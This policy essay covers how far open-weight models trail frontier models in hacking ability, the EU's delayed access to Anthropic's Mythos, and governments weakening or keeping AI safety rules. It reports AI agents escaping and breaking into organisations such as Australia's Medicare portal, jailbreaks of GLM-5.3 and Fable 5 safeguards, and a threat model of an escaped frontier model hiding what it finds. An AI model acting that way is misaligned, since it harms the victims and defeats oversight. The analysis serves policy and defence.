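A dangerous ability usually appears first in a model that only the developer and a few partners can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, therefore describes the time open-weight models take to catch up as "preparation time" for defenders. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

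A later estimate from Epoch AI is at the upper end of that range. In October, the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The lag is shorter on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model with the first public closed model that had the same score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

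Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The 64-day figure is the better measure of preparation time, because attackers could use the model from the day of its release. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the developers had more warning than anyone outside those companies.

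The gap between models varies by skill and by type of test. Z.ai's own results put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8% on one test, but well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4% against 78.0%, as eWeek reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

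Attackers may also get help before an open-weight copy exists, for example by tricking a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards. Once the weights are public, getting past the safeguards takes little effort. In simulated tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but other testers found similar weaknesses in the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

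Open-weight models are also cheap to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has made the most confident case for defence in *The zero-days are numbered*. Zero-days are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of them. In the past, Mozilla could only hope to make attacks too expensive for anyone without an enormous budget. It now thinks defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

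Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. It had fixed about 420 in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and better methods for steering them and filtering out false alarms.

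Defenders have some lasting advantages. They know their own code, they can test it before release, and a flaw they remove is gone for everyone who updates. But they have to be extremely thorough. Suppose a program has *n* flaws, defenders find and fix each one with probability *d*, and an attacker finds each one with probability *a*. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is

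1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With 100 flaws and an attacker who finds half of them, the results are:

| Chance that defenders fix each flaw | Chance that the attacker finds a way in |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

Going from 90% to 99% therefore achieves much more than it seems to. The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar models, the attacker will probably miss the same flaws the defenders miss, which helps the defenders. They lose this advantage if the attacker has a newer model.

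The case that attackers have the advantage depends more on published fixes than on undiscovered flaws. A patch shows which lines of code were faulty, so an attacker can work backwards from it. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers is called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the $1,000 Firefox attacks by GLM-5.3 could let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords if a user loaded a web page, even without clicking on anything.

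Closed source code is not much protection either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. It built another eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches. Attackers can therefore study any fix to learn how to attack users who have not yet installed it, and Mozilla's 423 fixes in a month gave them many to study.

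Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, leading American models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. GLM-5.2 helped where the American models refused, which also makes it useful to criminals.

AI probably helps defenders more than attackers when the target is a program like Firefox, which has a paid security team and updates itself, but it probably helps attackers more when the target is a fifteen-year-old hospital scanner whose manufacturer has stopped writing patches. Whether AI makes a country more or less secure overall therefore depends on how much of its important software is of each kind, and few governments have that information.

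### Patching against the clock

Suppose researchers use AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language that most websites run on. They report the flaws privately, and the maintainers publish an emergency fix. AI has helped defenders find the flaws before attackers did, but every site owner still has to install the fix.

Suppose word of the flaws leaks early. Some large sites limit access until they install the fix. Attackers soon break into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody reports mass attacks in the first five days.

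Installing the fix faster would leave attackers fewer targets. If a tenth of the remaining vulnerable sites install it each day, 81% are still open to attack after two days and 59% after five. If a fifth install it each day, 64% are still open after two days and 33% after five. An attacker who needs five days to build a tool would find just over half as many targets at the faster rate.

Limiting access protects a site that its owner cannot patch in time. An encyclopedia can close parts of its site for an afternoon, but a hospital's booking system or an emergency call centre has to stay available. Such services need a backup way to operate, or staff who can install a patch at night.

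The absence of mass attacks in those five days would be encouraging, but it would not show that the defence was good enough, because the attackers might have been slow or gone unnoticed. A government can get better evidence by scanning its country's public websites after each emergency and recording how many remain unpatched after one, three and seven days. If that number hardly changes from one emergency to the next while AI makes attacks faster, the country's defences are falling behind.

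### How the EU got access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws.

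About 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies had access to Anthropic's Mythos at first, and some British financial institutions received it later. No EU institution received access, although European banks run much of the same software. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for it. Anthropic and the European Commission held four or five meetings, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

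On the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join the programme. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. But ENISA said the two sides were still agreeing on the conditions. An official told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) that the priority was a framework for using the model securely.

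Neither side has published the points in dispute, but price was probably not the main one. Partners paid $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote, so reading 100 million tokens of code would cost $2,500, a small sum for an EU agency. The Next Web suggests that the talks covered where data would be stored, which systems ENISA could test and whether it could share its findings with national governments.

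While they were negotiating, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check the nationality of everyone using shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off worldwide, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) explains.

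American officials issued the order after learning of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked one narrow ability and did not justify such a broad order. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the company later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration attack. Within a week of the order, more than 100 American and allied security experts asked the US government to lift it.

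The British government asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance". But *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early users kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including two American companies, the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco.

Reports differ on what ENISA lost. Constantin lists it among the organisations that the order cut off, but ENISA had said less than two weeks earlier that the terms were not settled, so it probably lost the prospect of access rather than a working account. A meeting between ENISA and Anthropic planned before the order was still scheduled for 18 June, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

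In late June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. ENISA waited until September for Mythos 5 while negotiators discussed how far it could use the model. On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

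Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" on foreign access, confirming some of Europe's worst fears. *The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a milder reading, describing the order as a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, since the models became unavailable in America too. Both readings can be right, because the US government may not have been aiming at Europe but still showed that it could cut Europe off in a day.

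The order explains only part of ENISA's delay. The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, while ENISA waited about five months, counting from April. American limits on foreign use of Mythos 5 may have outlasted the shutdown, but ENISA also had no access in the two months before the order. A government that agrees on security, data and payment terms before the next model appears could avoid much of this delay without any change in American policy.

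### How much preparation time remained

A country's defenders lose part of the open-weight lag while they wait for access. The time they have left is

preparation time = open-weight lag − delay in getting access.

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts three months from June, when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations, which go back to Mythos Preview. The table combines both delays with the lag estimates above.

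| Open-weight lag | After a three-month delay | After a five-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 months (general ability, Raschka) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 months (hacking, AISI's lower figure) | 1 month | Nothing |
| 6–7 months (hacking, Epoch AI) | 3–4 months | 1–2 months |

These results are illustrative because the lags come from other models, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match Mythos 5. Defenders also need time to fix the flaws they find. If writing and installing fixes takes six weeks, even the best case in the table leaves only about two and a half months for searching.

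Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety tests, so they probably appeared around the end of the month. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview. If they are right, anyone could probably download a model with such abilities a week or two before the Commission announced ENISA's access.

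Epoch AI's figures suggest that Europe was luckier. Six or seven months before August was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so GLM-5.3 may have matched an older and weaker model. GLM-5.3's low score on building attacks fits this. AISI also warned that it could not predict from the lag it measured up to June whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability it saw in April.

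While ENISA waited for access, European users who installed security updates from Microsoft, Apple or Mozilla were as safe from the flaws those updates fixed as American users. But Europeans could not search for flaws in software that only they use, such as a national tax system or a regional hospital network, or decide for themselves what to check first. Access is therefore most useful to a country with a lot of its own software.

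*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that the dispute matters less than it seems, because freely available models have nearly caught up and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer expect to keep these abilities away from attackers. This is a good reason not to rely on restrictions for long, but a weaker argument against seeking early access, since defenders who wait for an open-weight equivalent get it on the same day as attackers.

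### Testing by agreement in the UK

Britain has arranged some access in advance. Its government set up what is now AISI in 2023, and developers voluntarily let the institute test some models before release. In 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

AISI's hacking tests show what such a body can learn. One set has 70 short tasks, ranging from problems suited to a data analyst with little security training to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. Another test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No staff defend the network, and the attacker faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so success in this test does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended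 bank.

Because AISI has run such tests since 2023, it can tell a large jump from normal progress. The jump it saw in April came from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre can use such results to warn hospitals and companies months before criminals have the same ability. The arrangement can also make products safer for everyone. OpenAI said in 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to fixes.

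The arrangement is weak because developers decide what to offer. Britain has no law that requires a developer to submit a model, wait for the results or fix what the testers find. A developer can also withhold its internal models, even though the OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 were under test or in internal use. The EU's AI Office has legal power to demand access for an evaluation, but that power exists to check whether a provider obeys the AI Act and would not necessarily give ENISA a tool for defending European networks.

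A good relationship with a company also does not protect a country from that company's government, as the refusal in June showed. Even so, British financial institutions had Mythos before any EU institution did. Having technical staff whom developers trust may have helped Britain, but its close security ties with the United States could also explain the earlier access.

Voluntary testing is most likely to fail when a test result would delay a profitable release. Outsiders could watch for this if AISI published how many leading models it tested before release, how many days it had to test each one, and whether the developer changed anything in response. Fewer days with each new model would be a bad sign, because more capable models take longer to test. Making testing a legal duty would prevent that, but developers might then tell the testers less than they do now.

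### Bargaining for access

Some proposals would give non-frontier countries more bargaining power over access to frontier models. A plan from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, is based on the idea that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. Under the plan, allies would provide that help but ask in return for continued access to frontier models, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

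| What the country could do | Why it might secure access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host data centres for frontier developers | The developer depends on the country too | The US government can still give orders to an American company |
| Use frontier AI widely | Cutting the country off costs the developer more | A cut-off hurts the country more as well |
| Invest in frontier developers | Investors can ask for guarantees | A guarantee from a company does not bind its government |
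| Support American foreign policy | The US gains from a strong ally | Britain is a close ally and still got no exception in June |
| Build ties with China | A second supplier makes threats credible | It could cost the country American trust and protection |

The plan's most forceful step is a threat to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside current political debate. Only a few places, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, could make the threat. The threat could also make the world less safe by speeding up the race between the United States and China. An even more extreme proposal, for a much later stage, would let allies disable or destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise, but this might cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

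In case access fails, Forethought adds a second stage, in which countries would press for superintelligent systems that refuse to help anyone attack or dominate other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this would be hard to verify. Making it binding would also require the United States to permanently give up some control over its own AI.

The German Marshall Fund article suggests a more modest step, a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over access before they lead to a shutdown. In its July 2026 action plan, the Commission also promises structured ways to get secure access to advanced models. Neither would bind an American president in an emergency, but either might have given Europe some notice in June.

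Small countries can also bargain over contract details, such as getting the same notice as American customers, access to each new version within a fixed number of days, and permission to share findings with hospitals and network operators. A clause about new versions might have given ENISA access to Mythos 5.1. This would have been a small concession for Anthropic, since ENISA had already passed whatever security checks the company wanted.

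The country also needs a fallback for weeks when it loses access to frontier models. It can download an open-weight model, which no foreign government can switch off, and train its security staff to use it. AISI lists this reliability among the benefits of open-weight models. The fallback would be several months behind the frontier and give no head start over attackers, but it is much better than having no model. Building a frontier model with other countries would give the country more independence but cost far more.

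### Which harms defence can hold down

Defence works best against harms that are frequent and individually small, because each failure does limited damage and shows defenders where to spend money next. A bank that stops most AI-assisted fraud can learn from the cases it misses, and a hospital that restores its records from a backup reopens within days.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against because one failure could kill many people. Screening DNA orders, early detection and vaccines help in combination, since each can prevent some of the harm that the others miss. If screening stops 80% of attempts and a fast response prevents 80% of the deaths from the rest, expected deaths fall by 96%. The reduction would be smaller if attackers chose pathogens that both measures handle badly.

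Large-scale loss of control is the hardest case because the open-weight lag no longer helps. Defenders may have a better model than criminals who use AI. But if a frontier model gets out of control, the attacker is the most capable system in existence, and it may still be inside the laboratory that built it. The lag in the formula above is then zero, so any delay in access makes the preparation time negative, and defenders in Europe would be working with an older model against a newer one.

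Asking the same model for help could be worse. A company whose newest model had escaped might use another copy to search its networks, but that copy could have the same faults and hide what it found. An older model might be more trustworthy but less able to detect the problem.

Some defences would still slow such a system down. It would need computers to run on, so better-protected data centres would make spreading harder. Power plants that staff can run by hand would be harder for it to use as leverage. Reports of small escapes might reveal a dangerous pattern while people could still switch the system off. But these measures only give someone time to stop the system, probably the developer or its government.

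## Keeping safety rules in force under competitive pressure

Defences mostly give someone else time to act, so a country still needs rules that bind developers. It must also keep those rules in force when local companies complain that their foreign rivals face none. Since 2023, several governments have delayed, narrowed or dropped AI rules, and most said they had to in order to compete.

Competition was sometimes the real reason governments weakened or delayed safety rules. In other cases ministers disagreed, officials missed a deadline or a company lobbied well, and competition was the easiest explanation to give in public. The difference matters because a government can plan around a missed deadline more easily than around a real loss of investment. Dates help to tell the cases apart, since competitive pressure cannot have caused problems that began before it did. It also helps to check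 whether the government relaxed the rules that burden its own companies.

### The liability law the EU dropped

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability. It dealt with negligence claims, which the EU's product liability directive leaves to national law. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's carelessness caused what its system did. The proposal could have helped claimants whom the product liability directive excludes, such as companies and public hospitals.

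The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, suspects American pressure and has told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump. The timing gives her suspicion some support, since the Commission announced the planned withdrawal in February 2025, the same week that Vice President JD Vance attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris.

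But the proposal was in trouble before then. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that France was questioning it well before Trump's election. Jozef Síkela, a European commissioner, told Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" among national governments and expected no agreement soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Síkela had a reason to blame the governments, but they did fail to agree for more than two years.

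Competition therefore probably explains why the Commission gave up in 2025 instead of waiting longer. It may also explain why some governments were reluctant from the start, though others could reasonably have thought that the new product liability directive was enough.

### The 2026 argument over bringing it back

The issue revived after AI agents escaped in the summer. On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in Parliament. Socialists, joined by the Greens, called for a new liability law. Van Sparrentak wants it to cover the testing and development of AI as well as its sale. That would close the kind of gap that the Medicare breach exposed in Australia. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed.

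Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply. She said that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones, and that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules.

Her argument is reasonable for a law that covers every company using AI. It is much weaker for a law that covers only frontier developers, because Europe has none and the law would apply almost entirely to its competitors. Some of those competitors may not object. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. The centre-right is also divided. Axel Voss, a German conservative, included liability in his own proposals for international rules.

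The Commission has not promised a new bill. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's largest retreat so far is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It postponed most duties for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the aim was to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Parliament approved the package in June 2026, and national governments gave their final approval at the end of that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined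 EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), about a month before the high-risk duties would have begun.

Supporters of delay had a practical reason as well as a competitive one. The European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show that they complied. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause the same year.

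In a July 2025 letter, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. The Commission let the duties for general-purpose models begin on time that August, a few weeks after it received the finished Code of Practice. It later proposed postponing the high-risk duties, for which no standards were ready. The missing standards seem to have contributed to that proposal, since competitive pressure alone would probably have led the Commission to postpone both sets of duties.

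The missing standards do not fully explain the Omnibus, though. The Commission could have let companies choose how to comply until the standards arrived, and the Omnibus also permanently softened some duties. The same package banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, so lawmakers were willing to add a rule when its purpose was popular and few legitimate businesses would suffer.

### Britain's missing frontier law

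The Labour Party won the 2024 British election after promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim more vaguely, but no bill followed. In January 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests that one possible reason was fear of losing investment, especially investment from American companies that can easily build elsewhere. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the companies he dealt with outspent the whole British state on innovation and that ministers should show some humility.

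By late 2026, the government was giving a different reason. In an interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law regulating frontier AI, and that no country could pass such a law by itself (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed making independent testing a legal duty. Officials feared that AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), which covers the same interview, quotes Reynolds as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

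Ritchie and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument. They say very strict and broad British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce global risk, because a developer might leave Britain's small market instead of changing how it builds its models. But they say doing nothing would leave British people exposed, with few ways to defend themselves. They propose a regulator whose requirements build on what developers have already promised and what the EU already demands. They add that most of the economic gains from AI will come from using it, so rules for a few developers need not reduce Britain's growth much.

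Their argument counts against some rules more than others. If Britain alone banned a model, British hospitals would lose it while criminals abroad kept it. But Britain could ask a developer for copies of the safety reports it already sends to Brussels, and the only loss would be the time spent sending them.

The evidence on access is mixed. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier AI law, yet its rate is almost two-thirds of the EU's, so other causes, such as privacy law or companies' own priorities, must explain most of the EU's rate. If adopting EU-style rules raised Britain's rate to the EU's, 4 more releases in every 100 would arrive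 late or not at all. That could matter a great deal if one of the 4 was the best tool for finding security flaws.

Britain got no exemption from the American shutdown in June 2026, despite its lenient rules. British banks did get early access to Mythos, which fits Reynolds's argument better.

Competition probably contributed to Britain's delay, in that ministers feared upsetting companies they depended on. In October, the government also still could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). It now wants an international agreement first, and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get one (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

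### American states against Washington

The Trump administration says that state AI laws would slow American companies down in a race with China. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the other methods the administration then tried. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed giving less AI funding to states with burdensome rules. An executive order that December set up a team to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them.

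A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and states kept legislating. California adopted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois approved a similar bill in 2026. But lawmakers removed most of the demanding parts of these bills.

| Proposed duty for developers | What happened to it |
|---|---|
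| Be able to shut a model down completely | California's governor vetoed the bill that contained it in 2024, and later state bills left it out |
| Hold back a model that poses too high a risk | New York dropped it before the RAISE Act became law |
| Have outsiders evaluate the model | California and New York dropped it, and Illinois kept it |
| Publish a plan for assessing and reducing the worst risks | California, New York and Illinois adopted it |
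| Report serious incidents | California, New York and Illinois adopted it |

Competition with China explains at most part of Washington's campaign. The federal government's looser limits on chip sales to China help Chinese developers far more than a Californian reporting requirement could. Kraus mentions another motive, a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Companies also have a commercial interest in following one national law instead of many state laws.

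The administration has been more willing to intervene when it sees a threat to national security. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered requiring developers to submit such models for review before release, but its June order made the review voluntary. By then, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release.

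At the end of June 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety. Two members of Congress, one from each party, had published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require much the same plans and disclosures as the state laws, but would stop states from making their own laws on AI development for three years. Democrats won both chambers in November and can now ask for more in return for overriding the states, which may change the bill's terms.

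Other countries have an interest in the result because they can read what California makes developers publish. If Congress replaced California's law with a weaker one, governments that relied on these disclosures would lose a source of information without having had a vote.

### Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia

Canada's main AI bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament for reasons unrelated to competition. The next government chose not to revive it, and its AI minister said he would put less weight on regulation and more on economic benefits. Canada hosted the G7 summit that June, and Kraus notes that the leaders' statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

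Japan never had strict AI rules to weaken. Its 2025 law mainly promotes AI research and use, and sets no fines for developers. South Korea passed a broader law, which took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Both countries want strong AI industries of their own, so competition probably shaped their laws. South Korea's grace period also gave companies time to learn what the law required.

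Australia proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024 but dropped them in December 2025 in favour of existing laws. The government's economic advisers had warned that the safeguards might hold back productivity. Australia has no frontier developer to protect, so the concern was that it would use AI too little. An OpenAI agent later broke into the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown. If the government does adopt tougher rules, that would suggest the economic case against them had depended partly on the harm seeming remote.

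### How the pressure reaches a government

A company's threat to delay a release is more believable than a threat to leave. If the developer in the earlier example of market access makes 3% of its sales in Britain, it earns $450 million a year there and will not leave over a rule that costs it $15 million a year. Holding back one new model for three months is much cheaper than leaving. If the delay loses the company a tenth of its British profit for the quarter, it costs about $11 million, less than a year of following the rule. A minister who keeps the rule may therefore be right that the company will stay, but still face three months of complaints from businesses that want the model.

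A safety rule that costs AI developers little can cost a country far more if the United States responds with tariffs. In February 2025, Trump signed an order describing tariffs and other measures against countries whose digital rules harm American companies. Suppose a country sells the United States $40 billion of goods a year and new tariffs cost its exporters 5% of that, or $2 billion. That is 200 times what a $10 million safety rule costs an American developer. The losses would fall on carmakers and farmers, who have no stake in AI policy and would have good reason to ask their government to give way.

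Lobbying by domestic firms may have mattered more than either threat. In 2022, France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. In June 2023, the new French company Mistral raised €105 million, and later that year France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. One of Mistral's co-founders, Cédric O, had been a French minister, and warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France changed its position a year before Trump's election, and the most obvious difference from 2022 was that it now had a company to protect. The duties on these models survived, but a country that hopes to build its own frontier developer should expect its support for strict rules to weaken as that company grows.

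The EU's choices also suggest that domestic companies influence it more than Washington does. American officials lobbied against the AI Act, yet its duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, began on schedule. The duties the EU postponed apply to thousands of European banks, manufacturers and employers.

Unfinished technical standards give all these groups a reason to ask for delay. A law may require a system to be "accurate", while the standard explains how to measure accuracy and what score is enough. Without the standard, an honest company cannot be sure that it complies, so its request for more time is fair, but companies that simply want weaker rules can make the same request. Industry experts also help write the standards, which gives companies some influence over how long the work takes. A government could reduce this risk by stating in the law that,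 if a standard is late, companies must still meet the duty using a method they choose and document.

### Pressure from incidents and voters

In the second half of 2026, governments also came under pressure to be stricter. In September, von der Leyen called for "pacing", or slowing down, the most advanced models (Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Uuk reports that in November, three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to be ready to use every enforcement power in the AI Act. Voss complained that developers were doing too little to avoid losing control of their models and that the Commission was not enforcing the Act well enough.

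In Britain, much of the pressure came from Parliament. In September, members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). That month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that use their systems (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

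The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed criticism, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in November. The committee, most of whose members belong to the governing party, found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. These include AISI's dependence on voluntary access, the lack of any duty on developers to report incidents, and the lack of any power to halt a dangerous release. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

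The government had already taken a small step on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill then before Parliament. Smith says the amendment would let ministers inspect and test the systems of AI companies anywhere in the world, and punish those that refuse. It could cover a developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government describes the more modest aim of understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Much will depend on detailed regulations that ministers plan to write after consulting industry, which will give companies another chance to weaken the powers.

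This pressure has mostly helped rules about dangerous models. On 21 October, the day before Parliament debated AI liability, EU governments agreed their position on a separate package to simplify data law. The package includes proposals to make it easier to train AI on personal data. A government can therefore become stricter about escaping AI agents while relaxing its broader digital rules.

Public concern may not last. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct that covered biological threats and self-replicating AI. Two years later, the G7 leaders' statement was almost entirely about growth. A government that wants lasting powers should probably legislate for them within a year or two of a serious incident.

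### Which rules lasted

The rules that survived mostly apply to very few companies. California's law has a revenue threshold of $500 million in the previous year as well as a computing threshold, so start-ups cannot plausibly claim it will ruin them. The EU's high-risk duties, by contrast, apply to companies in almost every industry, and many of them asked for a delay.

The surviving rules also require things that large developers already do. CSIS compared six American state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, a set of international commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them expected developers to assess and reduce their models' risks and to publish a safety plan. The most demanding state bills failed, while bills close to industry practice became law. After California adopted a mild law, other states moved towards its approach.

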